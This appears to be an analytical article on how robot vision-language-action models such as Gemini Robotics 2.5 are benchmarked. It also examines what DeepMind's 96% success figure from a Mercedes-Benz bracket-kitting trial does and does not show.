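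| VLA | SO-101, a low-cost arm | Franka arm | YAM, two arms | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82% | 42% | 20% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 78% | 84% | 94% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59% | 54% | 50% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40% | 16% | 75% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 37% | 41% | 30% | 0% |

The tasks differed between the two sets of tests, so practice doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a rise from at most 13% to as much as 94% is a strong reason to be cautious about DeepMind's results. The 93% score for the toolbox lid would be ordinary for a good VLA that had practiced on the same robot in the same room, but extraordinary without that practice.

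In one of the Franka tasks, closing a laptop, MolmoAct2 got the lid almost closed in 24 of 25 trials but fully closed it in only 7. Similar near misses might also explain the earlier Gemini model's 0% on the toolbox.

Extra training also changed the ranking of the five VLAs on the Franka, where π0.5 rose from last to first. The ranking before extra training would have misled a company that plans to post-train a model for its own work. Rankings also varied from robot to robot, which makes a single overall ranking of VLAs doubtful.

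Nguyen and colleagues needed far more comparisons for a stable ranking than the 100 in the RoboArena study. Across eight models and several kinds of robot, random subsets of about 1,100 comparisons put 90% of model pairs in the same order as the full data, and reaching 95% took about 4,800. When software chose to compare the models whose order was least certain, 400–500 comparisons were enough to reach 90%. The team also split the sites into two random halves and ranked the models separately in each. The two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs for the Franka and the YAM but only 59% for the SO-101, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

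*RoboChallenge* takes the opposite approach, with a fixed set of 30 tasks called Table30. The robots stay with the organisers, and developers connect their models remotely. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a page that tracks benchmark results, lists these scores from February 2026:

| VLA | Success rate | Progress score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DM0 | 37.3% | 49.1 |
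| π0.5 | 17.7% | 31.3 |
| π0 | 9.0% | 20.2 |

The three success rates are consistent with 112, 53 and 27 successes in 300 trials, or ten trials per task. With that many trials, the margin of error is at most about 6 points, so the order is unlikely to be due to luck. Newer models may have overtaken these since.

π0.5 succeeded in 18% of trials on Table30 and 94% on the two-armed YAM. Both figures are correct, but the training and the tasks differed. DeepMind's 75% for the hanging mug and DM0's 37% also come from different tests, so they don't show that Gemini is twice as good as DM0.

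A low score can also come from the robot's hardware, since some tasks are awkward with a simple gripper whoever controls it. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 18 real tasks on three kinds of robot, accounts for this by having expert operators do the same tasks by remote control. Each operator has more than 1,500 hours of practice. If they also struggle with a task, the equipment is probably part of the problem.

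### Testing a model that only partners can use

Outsiders can test Gemini Robotics 2.5 without DeepMind publishing it. In RoboArena, a model's owner keeps the neural network on its own server, which receives camera images from the robot over the internet and sends back movements. Atreya and colleagues designed the system partly for proprietary models. The RoboColosseum team tested GPT-6 Astra and the other two general models through their makers' online services, and two of the three did well. In 901 comparisons between a general model and a VLA, the general model made more progress in 394 and the VLA in 265, with 242 ties.

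Remote access has some drawbacks. The internet delay was negligible for slow table-top tasks, but could matter when a robot has to catch a slipping object. The owner's server also receives every image from the test, and those images could end up in the next model's training data. The owner can also replace the model with a better version halfway through, so organisers would need a promise that it stays fixed, and preferably a way to check.

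Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Version 2.5 supports the Franka Duo and Apollo 2. RoboArena uses a single Franka arm with a different gripper and cameras, so DeepMind would probably have to post-train the model for that setup. None of the four RoboColosseum robots has a five-fingered hand, and even the humanoid has grippers. These networks could therefore test version 2.5 on packing or sweeping, but only a laboratory with the SharpaWave hand could test it on jobs that need that hand.

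DeepMind could also keep the model private and still enter tests that allow training on the tasks beforehand. The RoboColosseum team publishes its 100 demonstrations per task, so DeepMind could post-train the model itself and connect it to the robots. Version 2.5 and its rivals would then have the same task demonstrations to train on, which the 200-task evaluation was not meant to ensure.

To check the 30–100% gain itself, evaluators would also need access to the July model, along with the task instructions, objects and end conditions. A random sample of 20 of the 200 tasks would be enough to start with. Running each model 20 times on each task would take about 27 robot-hours at two minutes a trial. The RoboColosseum project has promised academic laboratories and partners 10,000 hours of free testing.

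Testing in simulation also requires access to the VLA, because the model must respond to every new image the simulator produces. DeepMind can run such tests at any time, and a partner could if its agreement allows.

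## From the laboratory to the Mercedes-Benz production line

Apptronik, one of Google's robotics partners, has already used the new model outside the laboratory. In a trial with DeepMind on Mercedes-Benz production lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany, the Apollo 2 humanoid sorted metal brackets into trays. 凤凰网 reports that the lines were in use, that the robot worked autonomously and that DeepMind puts its success rate at 96%. Only one of the seven laboratory tasks in DeepMind's charts, serving pastries with tongs, has a higher success rate.

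### Brackets in the order of the cars

The job is called kitting. Cars with different equipment follow one another down the same line, so a bracket that fits one car may not fit the next. Workers pick the parts from bulk bins ahead of time and place them in trays in the order the assemblers will need them. The assemblers can then take the next part without searching for it.

In the trial, the ER model followed the workflow while version 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot had to find the right kind of bracket, free it from the heap and put it in the right place. Abel (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, written for the Argentine industry site AgendAR, that the brackets lay in the bins at random. Nearly every grasp therefore started from a new arrangement, which makes the task harder than picking up a single bracket from a marked spot.

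Google wants to automate the job so that technicians have more time for complex assembly, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The trial was a proof of concept to test whether the robot could do the work at all.

### A few weeks of post-training

According to 智东西, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of post-training for this job markedly improved the model's performance, and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real Mercedes-Benz line. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports the same statement. Neither account gives the success rate before post-training or before the move.

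Without those rates, "slightly" is hard to interpret. For example, a drop from 98% success on a practice line to 96% in the plant would be only two percentage points, but it would double the failure rate.

Training the robot for the job before the test is fair, since any plant that bought it would do the same. Most difficult work also still requires such training. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*, a digest of press coverage of the July release, notes that AI models can't yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training.

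The time that training takes matters to a buyer, though. A general model has a large advantage over conventional programming if a new type of bracket takes an afternoon of demonstrations, but a much smaller one if every new type takes another few weeks. The few hours that the On-Device model needs to adapt to a new robot are a poor guide to this time, because getting a robot to work at all takes less training than getting it to work reliably on a production line.

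The preparation may also have taken longer than those few weeks. heise online's *Humanoid robots* reports that by March 2025, Apptronik's robots had already been on trial at Kecskemét and in Berlin for about a year. In that time, Mercedes-Benz employees taught Apollo by remote control and with augmented reality, and the robots collected data in a production environment. If Apptronik or DeepMind used that material for the 2026 trial, a plant with no such history might need longer.

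### Why 96% and 40% do not conflict

Gemini Robotics 2.5 scored 40% on folding trousers in the laboratory. Much of the difference from the bracket result is probably because cloth, unlike metal, changes shape in the robot's hand.

The July model, which had no factory training, showed a similar gap. Its success rate was 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, which is rigid, but The Next Web, citing The Chosun Daily, reports rates of 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 40% for sealing a ziplock bag, which are both flexible.

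Practice on a single job probably explains much of the rest. The RoboColosseum results suggest that even 100 demonstrations of a task can help a lot, and the trousers were one of more than 200 laboratory tasks. A few weeks of work on trousers alone might raise the 40% considerably, but the bracket trial doesn't show by how much.

The partners could also choose a job that suited the robot. WardsAuto's *Mercedes uses AI and humanoid robotics in production overhaul* reports that in 2025 Jörg Burzer, then Mercedes-Benz's head of production, called it important to choose the right tasks for humanoids, meaning repetitive and hazardous ones. That is sensible for a factory, but it means the 96% result is for a promising job rather than for factory work in general.

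The trial's 96% is more useful to a manufacturer that wants robots to sort rigid parts than to one that wants a single robot for many jobs, which will learn more from the laboratory results. The trial shows little about how much better version 2.5 is than its predecessor, because the press reports give no result for the July model on the same brackets. *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026), in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, points out that Google published no comparison with people either. Abel argues that a person does this job almost without error, but gives no error rate.

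### One bracket or one tray

The most important missing detail is what counts as one success, which could be one correctly placed bracket or one complete tray. EconoTimes gives the 96% as the rate for "pick-and-pack operations", which suggests single brackets, but that wording is the only clue.

If the robot places each bracket correctly with a probability of 96%, and errors are independent, then

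chance of an error-free tray of *n* brackets = 0.96ⁿ

If 96% is the share of brackets placed correctly, about 66% of ten-bracket trays would have no errors. If it is instead the share of complete trays that were correct, the robot must have placed about 99.6% of the brackets correctly. The table shows both readings for different tray sizes.

| Brackets per tray | Error-free trays, if 96% is per bracket | Correct brackets, if 96% is per tray |
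|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 66% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 44% | 99.8% |

If each tray holds ten brackets, the first reading means 40 errors in 1,000 brackets and the second means about four. A plant manager might reject a robot with the first error rate but seriously consider one with the second.

Errors may not be independent. Suppose the robot fills 100 trays of ten and misplaces 40 of the 1,000 brackets. If no tray has more than one error, 60 trays are correct. But if the robot sometimes skips a position and places every later bracket one place too early, the errors cluster. If each bad tray has five errors, eight trays are wrong and 92 are correct. The plant therefore needs the error rate per tray as well as per bracket.

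It also needs to know what kinds of error the robot made. Anyone can see the gap left by a dropped bracket, but a bracket meant for a different version of the car fills the space. The mistake may go unnoticed until a worker tries to fit the part, when the car is already on the line and the correct bracket is still in the bin.

### How many brackets, and over how long

凤凰网 notes that DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials, the duration of the task or the line's cycle time. Monitor lists similar missing details, including how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked and how often people had to help them.

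A rounded figure of 96% requires at least 23 trials, but the actual number could be much higher. The table shows what three possible totals would mean. The last column assumes that each trial is one bracket and that errors are independent.

| Successes and trials | 95% Wilson interval | Error-free trays of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 22 of 23 | 79–99% | 9–93% |
| 48 of 50 | 87–99% | 24–89% |
| 480 of 500 | 94–97% | 53–77% |

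With 50 trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about one bracket in 90 to about one in seven. Most plant managers would want a more precise figure before planning staffing around the robot. With 500 trials the range is much narrower, but it still leaves a lot of doubt about complete trays.

The press reports give a single success rate, 96%, for the two plants that took part. If each plant contributed the same number of trials, that could be an average of 99% at one and 93% at the other. The second plant would then have seven times as many failures as the first, perhaps because of its lighting or the shape of its bins.

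The trial's length matters as well as the number of brackets. At 20 seconds per bracket (an invented figure), a robot would finish 500 attempts in under three hours. The result would be fairly precise for that morning, but it wouldn't cover a night shift, a worn fingertip or a new delivery of brackets with a slightly different finish. Plant managers would want results from several weeks of ordinary shifts, including days when something else went wrong.

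### Speed and human help

Robots that supply a production line have to keep up with it. Suppose a car leaves the line every 60 seconds and needs a tray of ten brackets. A robot that takes 20 seconds per bracket needs 200 seconds to fill a tray, so the plant would need four robots. At six seconds per bracket, one robot would be enough. The speed gain from the laboratory can't be used to estimate how many robots the plant would need, because it comes from other tasks and is given without times in seconds.

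Speed and success rate also affect each other, because the ER model can have the VLA repeat a failed step. If a robot has an 80% chance of getting a bracket right on each try, it will succeed within two tries 96% of the time. Retries take time, so a plant would want to know how often the robot succeeds within the time the line allows.

The robot's failures also create work for people. At 20 seconds per bracket, a robot handles 180 brackets an hour, and a 4% failure rate means about seven failures. If the robot detects each failure and signals for help, and a person needs half a minute to fix it, that person spends less than four minutes an hour on fixes. One attendant could look after several robots.

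If the robot does not detect its mistakes, somebody has to check all 180 brackets to find the seven bad ones. At five seconds per check, that takes 15 minutes an hour for each robot, not including the time to fix the errors. A camera system at the end of the bench might check them instead, but it would need its own test. For a factory, the share of errors that the robot detects may matter as much as the success rate.

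The 96% also depends on how DeepMind counted human help. If a worker untangled two brackets and the robot then finished the job, DeepMind could have counted the trial as a success, counted it as a failure or excluded it. 凤凰网 describes the robot as autonomous, which probably means that nobody steered it by remote control but doesn't rule out this kind of help.

Battery changes are another, smaller interruption. Apptronik has not published full specifications for Apollo 2, but the previous Apollo ran for four hours on one battery, according to Monitor. If Apollo 2 lasts as long, it would need at least one battery change during an eight-hour shift.

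### What Mercedes-Benz has said

Mercedes-Benz presumably has most of these numbers, since the trial took place on its production lines. But 凤凰网 and Monitor attribute the 96% figure to DeepMind or its parent company, and neither they nor Gasgoo quote anyone from Mercedes-Benz.

The company's earlier statements describe plans rather than results. Mercedes-Benz's *AI and humanoid robots* (2025) sets out an initial focus on repetitive work in intralogistics, the movement of parts within a plant. Apollo could carry components to the line and make first quality checks, while skilled workers would do the assembly. Kitting fits that plan. The company described autonomous operation as the next step, with development at its digital factory campus in Berlin. The 2026 trial therefore shows clear progress, even if 96% is too low for regular use.

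All About Industries' *Mercedes invests in humanoid robots* reports that Burzer also named the cost per robot as one criterion for using humanoids, and said that many activities still required people. According to Monitor, the price of Apollo 2 is not public. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the cost of a correctly filled tray, even if they guess the robot's speed.

All three companies have an interest in a good result. Mercedes-Benz announced in March 2025 that it would invest a low double-digit million-euro sum in Apptronik. Google was also among the main investors in Apptronik's funding round that year, according to NASA, which worked with the robot maker on earlier projects. Mercedes-Benz's participation is therefore weaker confirmation of the 96% than a report from a customer with no shares in the supplier would be. The investments are no reason to think the figure is false, though,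 and Mercedes-Benz would itself suffer if it installed a robot that held up its lines.

Another Apptronik customer, GXO, a logistics company that runs warehouses, has announced more formal conditions. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the two companies will test Apollo from 2027 in live operations such as picking, packing and moving containers. They will assess each use against jointly agreed productivity, safety and operational targets. A first deployment in North America could follow late in 2027, and the rollout of up to 1,000 robots over four years depends on meeting the targets. The announcement doesn't give the targets, so outsiders can't yet tell whether 96% would be good enough for GXO.

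## The remaining gap to human precision

The success rate in the factory trial was 96%, but the gap to human precision is unknown because nobody has published a human success rate on the same brackets. People also misplace parts sometimes, so the gap may be smaller than four percentage points.

When the previous model came out in July 2026, Kanishka Rao, DeepMind's director of robotics, called true dexterity a distant goal, The Star reports. He said robots move slowly because they have to pause over decisions that people make intuitively. He also said they learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

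DeepMind says on its product page that its next model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, "unlocks human-level dexterity". In July, Parada had still described this as a goal her team was working towards by improving precision and speed.

Rao was talking about an older model, but both statements could be true even of the same model, because "human-level" has several meanings. The narrowest meaning concerns range of movement. The sentence on the product page also mentions hands with 22 degrees of freedom, so it may mean only that the model can use a hand that bends in about as many ways as a human one. The July model controlled the same hand, so it would also be human-level in this sense.

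"Human-level" could also mean doing as well as a person on some tasks. Version 2.5 served pastries with tongs in 100% of trials, a success rate no person could exceed. But if the phrase means doing as well as a person on most things that hands do, the 40% for folding trousers rules it out, since most adults can fold trousers nearly every time. Rao's "true dexterity" is probably closest to this last meaning. On its page for the whole model family, DeepMind writes of "a new level of dexterity", which is easier to defend.

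### Five abilities to compare

A useful comparison with people would cover at least success rate, speed, placement accuracy, recovery from slips, and the practice needed for a new task, because a robot can match people on one measure and be far behind on another.

Comparing success rates requires giving the person and the robot the same task, and the task has to be hard enough that they don't both score 100%.

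When measuring speed, testers should time computing and moving separately. If a robot takes 60 seconds for a task and stands still for 20 of them while its models compute, faster computing could save up to a third of the time without the arms moving any faster. Any further savings would have to come from quicker or fewer movements.

Placement accuracy is the distance between where an object ends up and where it should be. Repeatability is how closely an arm can return to a previous position. A Franka arm can do this to within about a tenth of a millimetre, which is better than a person can do unaided. That doesn't help much if the robot misjudges the position of a socket by three millimetres, because the arm will consistently go to the wrong place and can fail to plug in a cable.

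Testers can measure recovery by causing a slip themselves, for example by nudging the object halfway through each trial, and counting how often the robot still finishes. To measure practice, they would count the attempts or demonstrations that a person and a robot each need to reach, say, 90% success on a task new to both.

The press reports on version 2.5 give no human score for any of the five.

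### A person at the controls

DeepMind's tests of the July planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, come closest to a human comparison. The planner gave the instructions, and either a person operating a robot remotely, a VLA on a real robot or a VLA in simulation carried them out. Google DeepMind reported these scores for ER 2 and the previous planner:

| Who or what carried out the instructions | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
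|---|---|---|
| Person operating a robot remotely | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| VLA on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| VLA in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% |

With ER 2, the person scored 14 points higher than the real VLA, though the published scores don't establish that both had the same tasks. The person still failed in about a quarter of cases. Some of those failures probably came from bad instructions, and others from the difficulty of working through a robot's arms.

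If the person's failures were all unavoidable and the VLA failed in those cases too, then the VLA succeeded in 60 of every 74 cases where success was possible, or 81%, compared with 76% under the older planner. The new planner raised the success rates of both the person and the VLA by 10 or 11 points, so the gap between them hardly changed. Better planning makes the whole system more useful, but on this evidence it does little to make the VLA's movements more like a person's.

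Besides moving more steadily, the person could interpret ambiguous instructions. Given the instruction "put it in the box", for example, a person can guess which box is meant, but a VLA may choose the wrong one. Part of the 14-point gap could therefore come from understanding instructions rather than from dexterity.

Remote operation also understates human dexterity. The operator sees the scene through cameras and usually feels little or nothing of what the gripper touches. With bare hands, the same person would be faster and would probably fail less often. A full comparison would therefore score the VLA, the remote operator and the bare-handed person on each task. The difference between the VLA and the operator would come mostly from the software, and the difference between the operator and the bare-handed person mostly from the robot's body and the controls.

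### Where the July model failed

DeepMind also published 11 success rates for the July VLA, all from one trained version of the network. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the same figures.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
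| | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sorting various tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands, a different model of hand | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |

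Four of the five SharpaWave results are below 50%, and DeepMind acknowledged that manipulation with several fingers "remains challenging". The lowest Inspire result, 45.7%, partly measures the humanoid's legs and torso, because the robot has to bend and keep its balance to reach the floor.

The grippers and hands had different tasks, so the table doesn't show that grippers are better at fine work. A gripper might do worse than 40% on the ziplock bag.

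The two light-bulb results are easier to compare because the robot, the hand and the network were the same. All five SharpaWave rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 trials per task. In that case, the 95% confidence intervals are 75–98% for unscrewing and 20–55% for screwing in, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The four lower rates, from 32% to 44%, are too close to rank.

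Unscrewing a light bulb is easier than screwing one in, because the thread holds the bulb upright and guides it out, and the fingers can grip it again if they slip. To screw a bulb in, the hand has to line up the base with a socket that may be out of view, start the thread straight, and keep the bulb upright each time the fingers let go to take a new grip.

An invented example shows how much recovering from a bad grip could matter. Suppose the job takes ten turns, each with a new grip, and 90% of grips hold. If a single bad grip ruins the attempt by tilting the bulb until the thread jams, the robot succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of trials. If it can recover from nine in ten bad grips, as it might while unscrewing, only 1% of turns end in failure and it succeeds in 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of trials. These rates are close to DeepMind's 36% and 92%, even though the same share of grips hold in both cases.

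In November, DeepMind reported that version 2.5 scored 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and that an earlier model had scored 0%. If the earlier model was the July one, it scored 32% on one dustpan task and 0% on another, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. A score that rounds to 52% requires at least 21 trials, and a robot with a true success rate of 32% would fail 21 trials in a row only about 0.03% of the time.

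DeepMind may have made the task harder, used a different robot or applied a stricter end condition. The baseline may also have been another model. If the two tasks were much the same, the fairer comparison would be 32% to 52%, a gain of 20 points instead of 52. Either way, the zero doesn't necessarily mean that the July model couldn't use a dustpan at all.

On its page for the model family, DeepMind gives screwing in a bulb as an example of finesse, but the task is not among the seven with published November rates. A new rate for it, with the same hand and end condition as in July, would be one of the best measures of progress in fine manipulation.

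### Touch, hidden contacts and small errors

People depend heavily on touch for this kind of work, and many can screw in a bulb in the dark. When a glass starts to slip, nerves in the fingertips detect the movement and the grip tightens within about a tenth of a second, before the person has thought about it.

The main VLA may have no sense of touch. Google DeepMind lists text, images and the robot's joint readings as the inputs for July's smaller On-Device model, though the main VLA may have others.

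Joint readings give some indirect information about force. If the software commands a finger to bend to 30 degrees and it stops at 25, something is probably in the way. This works for a firm squeeze, but friction in the finger's gears can hide a light contact. Joint readings also don't show where on the finger the contact is, or whether the object is sliding.

The cameras can't fully make up for the missing sense of touch. To seal a ziplock bag, the fingers have to press a narrow ridge into a groove all the way along the top. A person can feel the ridge click into place, but the click is hard to see because the thumb and finger cover the spot where the two halves meet, and from above a closed seal looks almost the same as an open one.

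Delayed corrections make the problem worse. If a VLA outputs its movements a second at a time, as in DeepMind's tests with generated video, and the object slips just after a sequence starts, the robot may continue the planned movements for most of that second. Shorter sequences would help, but the computer would have to run the network more often.

Small errors also grow towards the fingertips. A two-degree error at the wrist moves the end of a 15-centimetre tool by about five millimetres, and each finger joint adds its own error. A gripper avoids much of this once it has closed firmly, because the object stays fixed relative to the wrist and the robot can work out where it is. In a five-fingered hand, the object may shift each time a finger moves.

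Better data could reduce these errors, but good data for robot hands is scarce. The person recording a demonstration often can't feel what the robot's fingers touch, so they move more slowly and hesitantly than they would with bare hands. Teams also tend to keep the demonstrations that went well, so the training data contains many correct grips but few examples of how to recover from a bad one.

It's hard to say which of these causes matters most. DeepMind's remote-control scores suggest that missing touch isn't the whole explanation, since a person who probably got very little touch feedback still outscored the VLA. But those scores are for the planner's test tasks, not for light bulbs and ziplock bags, where touch may matter more.

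### Slips that the robot doesn't notice

A robot has to detect a mistake before it can recover from it. According to Google, ER 2 does this from continuous video instead of single images, so it can catch spills, slips and misalignments while the robot is still working. It judged success from video with 82.4% accuracy, up from 76.0% for its predecessor. In 57.4% of cases, it correctly identified which of five stages a task had reached.

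Suppose the VLA succeeds on 80 of 100 first attempts, and the planner classifies each result correctly 82% of the time. The planner then detects about 16 of the 20 failures. If the VLA retries each of those once with the same success rate, it succeeds on 13 more, for a total of 93. With perfect detection, the total would be 96.

The planner would also misclassify about 14 of the 80 successes as failures and have the robot redo finished work. This would waste time at the least, and the robot might pull apart a bag it had already sealed.

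### From 40 failures in 1,000 to one

Raising the success rate from 96% to 99.9% cuts failures from 40 in 1,000 to 1. The relative improvement in the success rate is only 4%, which would look trivial next to DeepMind's 30–100%.

Engineers usually eliminate the most common failures first. Suppose a robot fails in 400 of 1,000 attempts, and in 250 of those it approaches the part from the wrong side. Engineers will notice the pattern within an hour, and one round of extra training may eliminate most of those failures. When only 40 failures remain, they may have 20 different causes, such as two brackets hooking together, a reflection hiding an edge, or a part lying flat against the wall of the bin. Fixing any one of these improves the success rate by a fraction of a percentage point.

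Rare failures also take a long time to collect. The table's third column shows how long a robot must work, at an assumed 20 seconds per attempt, to produce 20 failures for engineers to study. The last column shows how many trials in a row must succeed before a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is above the one in the first column.

| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 | Time to record 20 failures | Successes in a row needed |
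|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 17 minutes | 6 |
| 96% | 40 | 2.8 hours | 74 |
| 99% | 10 | 11 hours | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 111 hours | 2,995 |

A single failure during the last test raises the required number of trials to about 4,700. The team also has to repeat the test after every change to the network, because training that fixes one rare failure can bring back another.

Simulation can help by producing rare situations on purpose, as long as engineers know which ones to build.

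Some of the remaining failures may come from planning rather than finger control. In DeepMind's 2025 tests on long jobs, the planner caused more than half of the failures. Others may come from a damaged part or an empty bin. A person would set the bad part aside or ask for more parts, so these failures still count towards the gap with people, but more manipulation training won't fix them.

The 99.9% target is only an illustration. A plant could measure its own workers' error rate by counting the wrong brackets they put in the trays over a few weeks. If they make five errors in 1,000, the robot needs to cut its failures by a factor of eight to match them, instead of the factor of forty needed to reach 99.9%.

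### Learning from mistakes

Rao's remark about learning from one or two mistakes concerns a difference between people and robots that a success rate doesn't measure. A person who jams a bulb in its socket backs it out, straightens it and tries again, and usually holds the next bulb straighter from the start. A robot with a VLA may manage the second try, but its network normally doesn't change while it works, so it starts on the next bulb with the same tendencies. To change them, engineers have to collect recordings, retrain the network and test the result.

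Even the roughly 200 examples the On-Device model uses for a new robot are much more practice than the one or two mistakes a person might learn from, and the Mercedes-Benz brackets took weeks. The comparison slightly favors people, since an adult who picks up an unfamiliar tool has already spent decades using their hands.

One way to narrow the gap is to train the robot on its own practice attempts. Physical Intelligence did this with π*0.6 in 2025. The robot attempted a task many times, and people sometimes took over by remote control to correct it. A second network learned to estimate from the camera images how close the robot was to finishing successfully. Training favoured movements that had improved this estimate. Unlike ordinary demonstrations, the recordings included the robot's own mistakes and ways to recover from them.

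On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso and assembling boxes, Physical Intelligence reported that the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. This is good evidence that practice on the robot improves on demonstrations alone. Later rounds of practice would probably achieve less, because each one leaves fewer failures to learn from. Even if every round halved the failures, a robot would need six rounds to go from 40 failures in 1,000 to fewer than one. The π*0.6 robots had grippers, so the result doesn't show how much the same practice would help a five-fingered hand.
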